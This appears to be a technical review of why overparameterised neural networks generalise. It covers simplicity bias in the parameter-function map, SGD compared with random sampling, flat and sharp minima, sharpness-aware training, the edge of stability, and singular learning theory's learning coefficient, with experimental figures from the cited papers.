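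Muon, a newer optimiser for large networks, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes all the non-zero singular values of each update roughly equal. Weak patterns then grow as fast as strong ones, which counteracts the tendency Arora and colleagues found in deep products of matrices. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compared an idealised Muon with gradient descent on a linear classifier whose inputs are matrices. Each input combined a signal shared by its class with its own random pattern, which the classifier could use to memorise a wrong label.

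One simulation used 100 examples, each with a 45% chance of having its label flipped. Gradient descent and an idealised version of Muon both fitted all the labels after a single step. When the individual patterns shared a common direction, the idealised Muon predicted new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent did little better than guessing. When the patterns pointed in many directions, gradient descent was much more accurate.

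This happens because the update weights every direction equally. Patterns that share a direction take up only one of these directions, however strong they are, so they can't outweigh the signal. If the patterns are spread over 100 directions, each of those directions gets as much weight as the signal. Neither optimiser's bias is better for all data. Braun and colleagues also proved that a single step of the idealised Muon can fit all the noisy labels and generalise well, even where continued training leads to a worse solution.

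### Lucky subnetworks or new escape routes

Extra parameters may also help by making training more likely to succeed. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin showed that a large trained network often contains a much smaller one that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. They called these smaller networks winning lottery tickets. They conjectured, but did not test, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets.

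In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) argue against this conjecture. They trained networks with four hidden units to imitate another network of the same size and kept the starting weights that led to success. When they added one more unit with random weights, only about 65% of the runs succeeded. A winning ticket therefore does not guarantee success, because the rest of the network can disrupt it. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, they restored some pruned connections, with weights chosen to oppose the ticket's first training step, and accuracy fell.

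The chance of success also grows too slowly with network size to fit the usual lottery explanation. A network with eight hidden units contains 70 groups of four. If each group failed independently 90% of the time, all 70 would fail only about 0.06% of the time. In the experiments, the failure rate fell much more slowly than such calculations predict. But groups that share units don't succeed or fail independently. Some more conservative ways of counting tickets came closer to the data, so a revised version of the explanation might still hold.

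Martinelli and colleagues propose that extra units help by creating new directions in which the loss can fall. Suppose training is stuck at a local minimum, where every small change in the parameters raises the loss. We can replace one hidden unit with two copies that split its output weight between them, which leaves all the predictions unchanged. Training can then change the two copies separately, which often lets the loss fall further. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari established the underlying mathematics in 2000 for networks with one hidden layer, and later work extended it to deeper ones.

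Martinelli and colleagues trained a network with three hidden units to imitate one with four, and it got stuck. When they split one of its units in two at the start of training, the resulting four-unit network slowed down near the loss where the first had got stuck, but then kept improving until it matched its target.

This explains how extra units help training reach a low loss, but Martinelli and colleagues explicitly leave generalisation aside. Such escape routes can also help a network fit random labels, so they don't explain why the solution that training finds for real labels predicts well on new data.

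## Would almost any network that fits the data generalise?

If most parameter settings that fit a training set also predict new examples well, then generalisation comes mainly from the architecture, and the implicit bias of gradient descent matters little. Researchers have tested this idea by choosing parameters at random. Random networks are much more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones, and in small experiments the networks that fit their training data predict new examples much better than chance. Gradient descent usually finds networks that predict better still, by a margin that depends on the amount of data and the shape of the network.

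### From parameters to functions

Many settings of a network's parameters produce the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the parameter-function map, the rule that links each setting to the function it produces. P(f) is the probability that parameters drawn at random, before any training, produce the function f.

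A single unit with two binary inputs shows how uneven these probabilities can be. Let the unit output 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, and draw all three parameters evenly from the range −1 to 1. The unit can produce 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs. The function that always outputs 1 and the function that always outputs 0 each have a probability of 13/48, or about 27%. The function that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 has a probability of 1/48, or about 2%, because b must be negative and the two weights must outweigh it together but not individually.

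Valle Pérez and colleagues measured such probabilities for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about

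1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution made very little difference.

The common functions were all simple. The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. Nobody can compute it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on how well the list of the function's 128 outputs compresses. Their theoretical argument gives the bound

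P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f.

The bound holds because a common function always has a short description. At most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so about 10 bits are enough to pick one of them from a list. Anyone who knows the architecture could reconstruct that list, and the architecture has a short description. So no function can be both common and complex. The bound doesn't prove that some functions are far more common than others; the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

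Even a random search can generalise if random parameters produce the right function often enough. Suppose one draw in 1,000 produces the true function, on average, and we keep drawing until a network fits 100 training examples. The true function always fits, so we need at most 1,000 draws on average. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits all 100 examples with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. The chance of accepting a function at least that bad is therefore at most about 1,000 × 0.00003, or 3%. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces this argument to earlier papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues.

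That calculation doesn't include the number of parameters, so a larger network will not necessarily generalise worse. But the argument requires random parameters to produce the true function reasonably often. The seven-input network predicted poorly when the target function was complex, so the explanation also depends on real data being fairly simple.

### Does SGD find the functions that random draws favour?

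Suppose functions A and B both fit the training data, and random parameters produce A 1,000 times as often as B. If we draw random parameters and keep only the networks that fit, we will still find A 1,000 times as often. The training data rule out some functions but leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. In the form of Bayes' rule, for any f that fits,

P(f | data) = P(f) / (total probability of all functions that fit)

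SGD could be biased towards quite different functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this by training a fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times from different starting weights and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to label those images. They then drew a million labellings from an approximation to the probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

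The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the results under both methods. The 913 labellings that both methods found made up 97.70% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the random draws. SGD did slightly worse on this task, with an average test error of 1.88% compared with 1.61% for the random draws. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also found strong correlations when they used other optimisers, convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and a network that classified film reviews. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the networks' inductive bias.

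The random draws in this comparison came from a Gaussian process, because no feasible number of draws from actual networks would produce one that fits 10,000 images. A Gaussian process matches random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide, and Pakman and colleagues object that the approximation doesn't apply directly to practical networks. The trained network had 1,024 units in each hidden layer, and very wide networks can train much like kernel machines, so its width may account for some of the agreement. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues cite work by Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled networks of finite width and found larger differences from SGD.

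### Weakening the preference for simplicity

Even if SGD matched random draws perfectly, that would not show that a preference for simple functions makes the predictions good. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by varying its strength. They used tanh units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. If the random weights of such a network have a large standard deviation, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs then get unrelated outputs, and complex functions become more common.

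The networks had ten layers of 40 units and learned functions of seven binary inputs from 64 of the 128 possible input combinations. On simple target functions, networks with a standard deviation of 1 had much lower test error than networks with a standard deviation of 8. Both did poorly on very complex targets. Picking at random, with equal probability, from the 2^64 functions that fit the training examples did no better than guessing.

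Even with a standard deviation of 8, random parameters produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function. This preference was still too weak to outweigh the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), random draws produce every level of complexity about equally often. The networks with a standard deviation of 1 came close to this balance. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions with 20 more bits of complexity would together turn up about 1,000 times as often.

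In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues also predicted how complex the functions that training finds would be. They used only the random-draw probabilities and the chance that functions of each complexity would fit the training set. The predictions captured the main trends in the functions that a variant of SGD found, although the calculation included nothing about SGD.

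Test error also rose with the standard deviation in networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. These results are harder to interpret, because changing the standard deviation also changes where SGD starts, and large starting weights can harm SGD for other reasons. Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept that SGD may add useful biases. They want to explain why large networks generalise at all, and they treat how to improve a good network as a separate question.

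### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the role of gradient descent by removing it. Their guess-and-check method redraws all the parameters at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. With small training sets, this method and another that used no gradients both achieved test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

The volume hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that generalise badly, so training is more likely to end at a good one. Pakman and colleagues regard this as a consequence of the preference for simple functions, not as a separate explanation. Whether a setting generalises depends on the new examples as well as on the network, so a large volume of good settings itself needs explaining.

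Guess and check works only for tiny problems. A method that labelled examples by tossing a coin would fit 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion. With ten classes, even 30 examples would take about 10^30 attempts. A preference for simple functions can improve these odds, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

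Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found that the apparent tie between SGD and guess and check depended on the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 small convolutional networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn evenly from −1 to 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check reached 82.8%. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

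Starting weights between −1 and 1 were too large for these networks. They made the outputs so large that the loss was close to zero as soon as the network classified every example correctly. The gradients then almost vanished, and SGD stopped improving the network while some examples were still close to the boundary between the classes. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which class gets the higher score.

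Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified all the training examples correctly, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. On this task, SGD itself is therefore biased towards some of the networks that fit the data over others.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of their networks, using at most 32 training examples. Wider networks had higher test accuracy when trained with SGD. Width made little difference to the accuracy of guess and check, or to how often a random network fitted the data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. Adding layers consistently lowered the accuracy of guess and check, and either lowered the accuracy of SGD or left it about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of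 depth to the architecture, but expect depth to help with more data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question mathematically for matrix factorisation, in which a product of matrices must fill in the missing entries of a table. It proves that as the matrices get wider at a fixed depth, guess and check becomes no better than chance, and any advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. As the product gets deeper at a fixed width, the probability that guess and check fails shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. Small experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with these results.

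Each entry of a product of wide random matrices is a sum of many random terms. As the width grows, the entries become almost independent of each other, so known entries are almost no help in predicting missing ones. A product of many narrow random matrices tends towards rank 1, because repeated multiplication makes the strongest pattern dominate the rest. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6. Depth therefore helps to predict missing entries if the true matrix also has low rank.

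In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) also found that depth helped, using a small fully connected network and points arranged in spirals. Among solutions that fit the training data perfectly, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. These results need not conflict with those of Peleg and Hein, because depth changes which functions random networks tend to compute, and that change may help on one task but not another.

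### How the amount of data changes the result

Guess and check can't handle more than a few dozen examples. Yang and colleagues got round this limit with a molecular simulation technique from statistical physics, which they used to estimate how much parameter space corresponds to each level of training and test performance. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's group used much more data than Peleg and Hein, and found that in many models the good fits occupying the most parameter space performed at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

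Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, and tested sizes in between. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, so that every network was one of a finite number. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through these networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and accepts a move with probability

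min(1, estimate for the old combination / estimate for the new one)

The method raises its estimate for a combination at every visit, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show their relative sizes. Pakman and colleagues could then look up the most common test accuracy among networks that fitted the training set exactly. A network picked at random from that group would almost certainly have that accuracy. The longest run took 645 hours.

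The table gives test accuracy for their smallest network. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing in ten categories. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on both data sets.

| Data | Training examples | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
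| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Gradient-based training led by 5 to 14 percentage points with 600 examples, a smaller advantage than with 30 examples in every case across three architectures and both data sets. The advantage grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples in some cases, though accuracy often varied by several points between training runs.

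Random sampling can fall further behind gradient descent in relative terms even as the gap in percentage points shrinks. On MNIST, it made about 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and about 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from about 1.6 to 1.4. The results support the view that gradient descent matters less as data grow, but they don't establish that its advantage eventually disappears.

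### The chance of drawing a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, study volume in larger networks without sampling random fits. They start from a trained network and move its parameters in a random direction until its predictions change by more than a small threshold. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region, and hence the chance that random starting weights would land in it.

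For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate this chance at about

1 in 10^360,000,000

The threshold was 0.01 nats, a very small average difference between the predicted probabilities. The true chance may be much higher than estimated, because most of the region's volume comes from a few directions in which it extends very far, and random directions tend to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose used information from the optimiser to look for such directions, which raised the estimates, but they don't know how close the new estimates are to the true value.

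The volume hypothesis compares only networks that fit the data, so such a tiny chance isn't evidence against it. Fits that generalise badly could be rarer still. Scherlis and Belrose therefore trained one image classifier normally and another with an extra penalty that made it perform badly on held-out images while still fitting the training set. The second network ended up in a smaller region, as the hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis is about the total volume of good fits and of bad fits, and comparing two networks doesn't show how many regions of each kind there are.

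Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples networks exactly in proportion to their volume. They find it more plausible that a region's volume determines how likely training is to end there, and the optimiser determines where in the region it settles.

### Dividing the credit

Both explanations can be right because they answer different questions. One way to compare them is to divide a random fit's improvement over guessing by a trained network's improvement. In the MNIST results above, random sampling achieved about 40% of SGD's improvement with 30 examples and about 91% with 600. In Peleg and Hein's test with 16 images and two classes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the share was about 71%. The architecture's preference for simple functions therefore explains much of why these networks generalise at all.

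The architecture alone explains only part of how accurate trained networks are. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD cut the test error in Peleg and Hein's experiment from about 17% to under 4%. Gradient descent matters most when a wide network learns from few examples, or when the architecture is biased towards functions that don't suit the task, as in wide matrix factorisation. Randomly chosen networks that fit the training data come closest to the accuracy of trained ones when there are more data, or when a deep, narrow model is biased towards the right kind of function.

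Apart from the density estimates by Yang and colleagues, the direct evidence comes from small networks, simple data and at most a few hundred training examples. Nobody can yet randomly sample networks that fit the data when ordinary networks are trained on millions of examples, so it is unknown how much the training algorithm contributes to generalisation at that scale.

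## Do flat regions of the loss explain generalisation?

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss. It can end in a sharp region, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss a lot, or in a flat one, where the same change makes little difference. According to an old proposal, training tends to end in flat regions, and the networks found there predict new examples better. This proposal concerns the shape of the loss around a single solution, whereas the volume hypothesis compares the total volume of good and bad fits.

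### Why flatness might help

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change δ in the parameters θ raises the loss by about

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ · Σ hᵢ δᵢ²

Here δᵢ is the size of the change along the i-th principal direction, and hᵢ is the curvature (second derivative) of the loss in that direction. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. Researchers usually measure sharpness by the largest curvature or by their sum, and a flat minimum is one where these are small.

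Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, argued that flat solutions take fewer bits to write down. Suppose weight i can move by up to Δᵢ in either direction before the training error exceeds some tolerance. We then need to record that weight only to within Δᵢ, and the whole network takes about

bits = −Σ log₂ Δᵢ

If the range over which one weight can vary without noticeably raising the loss widens from ±0.001 to ±0.1, describing the network takes about 6.6 fewer bits. A network with a short description has less room to store the noise in its training data. Description-length bounds turn this idea into a guarantee about generalisation.

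Their training method added this number of bits to the error as a penalty. In one test, networks learned from 200 noisy examples to tell whether a point lay to the left or right of a line. No method can get below 9.27% error on this task. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained with the penalty ended at most 0.25 points above it. The penalty also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of flatness from that of a smaller network. *Flat Minima* (1997), a fuller account, reports that the method also beat weight decay at predicting the stock market.

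### Large batches and sharp minima

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived interest in flatness. Large batches let engineers divide the work among many machines, but networks trained with them often had lower test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks both with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss, then expressed its increase over the solution's loss as a percentage of one plus the solution's loss.

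| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
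| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% throughout, so the large-batch networks had fit their training data. Keskar and colleagues proposed that small batches give noisy gradients, and that the noise pushes the parameters out of narrow minima of the loss but not out of broad ones. Even the narrow minima that the large-batch networks reached were steep in only perhaps 5% of directions and fairly flat in the rest.

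Some of their results fit the proposal less well. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Data augmentation and two other remedies recovered part of the lost accuracy but still led to fairly sharp solutions.

Larger batches also mean fewer parameter updates in each pass through the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the accuracy gap to this and eliminated it by adjusting the number of updates. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that, with a suitable learning-rate schedule, batches of up to 8,192 images did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet. The 2016 experiments showed that sharpness and poor accuracy can occur together, but both may therefore have come from how the networks were trained.

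### The same function can be flat or sharp

A more basic objection came from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. It concerns networks of ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z. Take a network with two positive weights that computes a·max(bx, 0), and one training example with input 1 and target 1. The output is ab, so the loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

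and every pair with ab = 1 fits exactly. At such a pair, the curvature is b² when only a changes and a² when only b changes, and the two add up to a² + b². At a = b = 1 the sum is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is about 100, yet the network computes the same function and makes the same predictions for every input.

The same rescaling works in any ReLU network, because we can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's by it. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with some curvature can be rescaled to make its largest curvature as high as we like without changing the network's outputs. We can therefore make a network that generalises well sharper than one that generalises badly, and it will still generalise well.

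Measuring the volume of the flat region doesn't help. In the example, the output stays within 0.01 of the target as long as b is between 0.99/a and 1.01/a. This strip gets thinner as a grows, but it never ends. Its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is about 0.046, and each further tenfold increase in a adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues showed that the flat region around every minimum of such a network has infinite volume, which makes all minima equally flat by this definition.

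*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats the objection as a critical limitation. The objection does rule out curvature alone as the explanation, but training may rarely reach these artificially rescaled settings. In the example, weight decay also penalises a² + b², so the flattest way to compute the function is the one with the smallest weights. Wilson replies that SGD and weight decay also depend on how we write the parameters. Wilson also argues that the link between flatness and generalisation isn't a coincidence, since flatter solutions are easier to compress and tend to have wider boundaries between classes.

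### Training for flatness

If flatness helps, then seeking it deliberately should improve predictions. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the ordinary loss with the worst loss nearby:

minimise over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

At each step, their method (SAM) computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, and computes the gradient again there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. In the two-weight example, moving 0.05 uphill raises the loss to about 0.003 from a = b = 1 and to about 0.125 from a = 10, b = 0.1, so SAM favours the first setting.

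SAM needs two gradient calculations per step, so Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training up to twice as many epochs. SAM still reduced the test error of a Wide ResNet trained with strong data augmentation, from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

It is less certain that SAM works by finding flat minima. Its second gradient is an approximation that omits some terms, and when Foret and colleagues restored them in an early experiment, the results got worse. They also recommend that each processor compute its own uphill step from its share of the batch, so the steps don't reflect the sharpness of the loss on the whole training set.

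### Does sharpness predict test error?

One answer to the rescaling objection is to measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 5% takes the output from 1 to 1.1025 whether a = b = 1 or a = 10 and b = 0.1. Researchers call this measure adaptive sharpness.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested whether sharpness predicts test error. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of any two models always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found that sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation in convolutional networks trained on small data sets, though not under the standard definitions of sharpness.

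The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness also didn't identify the best of 72 ImageNet classifiers based on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. Not all the ImageNet transformers had fitted their training data, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Two versions of the sharpness measure gave correlations of 0.30 and −0.36 for the ResNets, and one gave −0.68 for the transformers.

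Sharpness predicted test error well among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. Within these groups, higher learning rates also led to flatter solutions. Flatness may therefore look like a cause of lower test error wherever a high learning rate happens to reduce it.

They also studied a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, and found that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. On suitably scaled data, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and another equals the largest absolute coefficient. The first version gives 3 for coefficients of (3, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1), so it rates (3, 0, 0, 0) as flatter. The second gives 3 and 1, so it rates (3, 0, 0, 0) as sharper. The first version suits problems where few inputs matter, and the second suits problems where many do. Even the right version had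 a correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss in their simulations.

### How step size limits sharpness

The learning rate limits sharpness because gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature is too high. Along a direction with curvature h, one step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.01 and h is 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. If h is 250, the factor is −1.5 and the distance grows. The limit is h = 2/η, or 200 here.

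In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that when networks are trained on the full batch, the largest curvature usually rises to this limit, 2/η, and then hovers at or just above it. The training loss then goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling in the long run. When they reduced the step size during training, the curvature immediately began rising again.

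When gradient descent trained one network on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitesimal steps, the largest curvature of the loss rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Gradient descent therefore moved towards sharper regions in these experiments, and only its step size limited how sharp they became. Cohen and colleagues don't know why the curvature rises, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming a connection with generalisation. Under SGD the curvature doesn't settle at a fixed level, though large steps and small batches keep it lower.

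A limit on curvature doesn't necessarily limit what a network can learn. With a step size of 0.05 the limit is 40, so gradient descent can't settle at a = 10, b = 0.1, but it can settle at a = b = 1, where the network computes the same function. The limit rules out a function only if every parameter setting that produces it is too sharp.

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, worked out when this happens in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They build on earlier proofs that the limit restricts the sum of the hidden units' sizes, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. That factor includes the square of the share of training inputs that activate the unit. This squared term alone makes the factor 2,500 times smaller for a unit active on 1% of the inputs than for one active on half of them, so units that respond to only a few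 examples can grow large and memorise them.

If the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a flat cut can separate any one of them from the rest, so each example can have its own unit. Liang and colleagues proved that a network with at most n units can then fit any n labels between −D and D with a largest curvature of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 examples with labels of +1 and −1, that bound is 1.003. The step size of 0.4 in their experiments allows a curvature of up to 5, so it does not prevent memorisation.

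The limit does help when the inputs lie on a few flat pieces of low dimension m inside a larger space. The generalisation gap of every network below the limit then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), apart from logarithmic factors, and the exponent doesn't depend on the dimension of the larger space. This rate is slow even when the pieces are lines (m = 1), because halving the bound then takes 64 times as much data.

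In experiments with 50 input features and label noise of variance 1, a network trained on points from a sphere had a final squared error of 1.02 relative to the noise-free targets, so it had memorised the noise. The same network trained on points from 20 lines had a final error of 0.07. Liang and colleagues also trained networks on 30,000 MNIST digits and on as many random Gaussian inputs, with targets from the same function. The network trained on Gaussian inputs fitted the noise quickly, but the one trained on MNIST did not do so for tens of thousands of steps. Flatness can therefore contribute to generalisation on structured data, although the proofs don't yet cover deep networks.

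### Counting parameters by volume

Rescaling is possible because many parameter settings give the same function. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses this to replace the number of parameters with a better measure of complexity. It describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every setting a weight proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on n examples.

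If each setting of the parameters gives a different function and the loss is bowl-shaped around the best setting, classical theory predicts that the learner's loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about d/(2n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. For the small Inception network trained on 50,000 images, the predicted excess is about 16.5, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a total loss of 2.3.

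In singular learning theory, a learning coefficient λ takes the place of d/2. It describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as we demand a better fit. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, states the rule for settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum:

volume ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, has a much weaker effect than λ.

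Compare two losses with two parameters each, w₁² + w₂² and w₁²·w₂², for parameters between −1 and 1. The first is below ε inside a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, which is half the number of parameters. The second is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the nearly optimal settings form a cross along the two axes, with area

4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

For the cross, λ is ½ and m is 2. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the disc's area shrinks 100-fold, from 0.031 to 0.00031, but the cross's area shrinks only about six-fold, from 1.32 to 0.22.

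The coefficient also avoids the rescaling problem, because rescaling changes the constant c but not the exponent λ. In the network with weights a and b, the volume near any exact fit shrinks as √ε, so λ is ½ both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1.

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), λ is at most d/2 and often less, and the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner is about λ/n. If λ were 5,000 for the Inception network, the predicted excess would be 0.1 instead of 16.5. But the theory doesn't guarantee that λ is small. It depends on the network and the data, and has to be calculated or estimated.

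The theory also describes how a Bayesian learner chooses between regions of parameter space. With n examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

n · L + λ · ln n

where L is the lowest loss in the region. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. The learner prefers the first until it has about 43,000 examples, and then switches to the second. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares this switch to a phase transition in physics. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ wins, as *Patterning* (2026) explains.

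### Does SGD behave like a Bayesian learner?

SGD follows a single path through the parameters and doesn't weigh all the possible settings as a Bayesian learner does, so results about Bayesian learners may not apply to it. In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023), Hoogland called flatness "oversold" and singular learning theory the most likely route to a theory of deep learning. Commenters objected that the theory hadn't yet predicted any non-trivial property of real networks. By 2025 Hoogland described the Bayesian learner as an idealised model of SGD whose predictions researchers must check against real networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, and calls its link to SGD conjectural.

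Researchers have mainly replied by measuring λ near the solutions that SGD reaches. They start from a trained network and run gradient descent with added random noise, staying close to the starting point. The more directions in which the loss stays low, the less the noise raises it. In Larsson's worked example, the average rise in loss is λ/β, where β is the strength of the descent relative to the noise, so multiplying the rise by β gives λ.

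*From Global to Local* (2025) reports such estimates for language models with up to 100 million parameters, and notes that changes in λ during training coincide with changes in a model's behaviour. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) lists several more studies that support applying the theory along the path of SGD. These measurements show that λ reflects a real property of trained networks. A more direct test of whether it explains generalisation would compare λ with test error across many separately trained networks, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did for sharpness.

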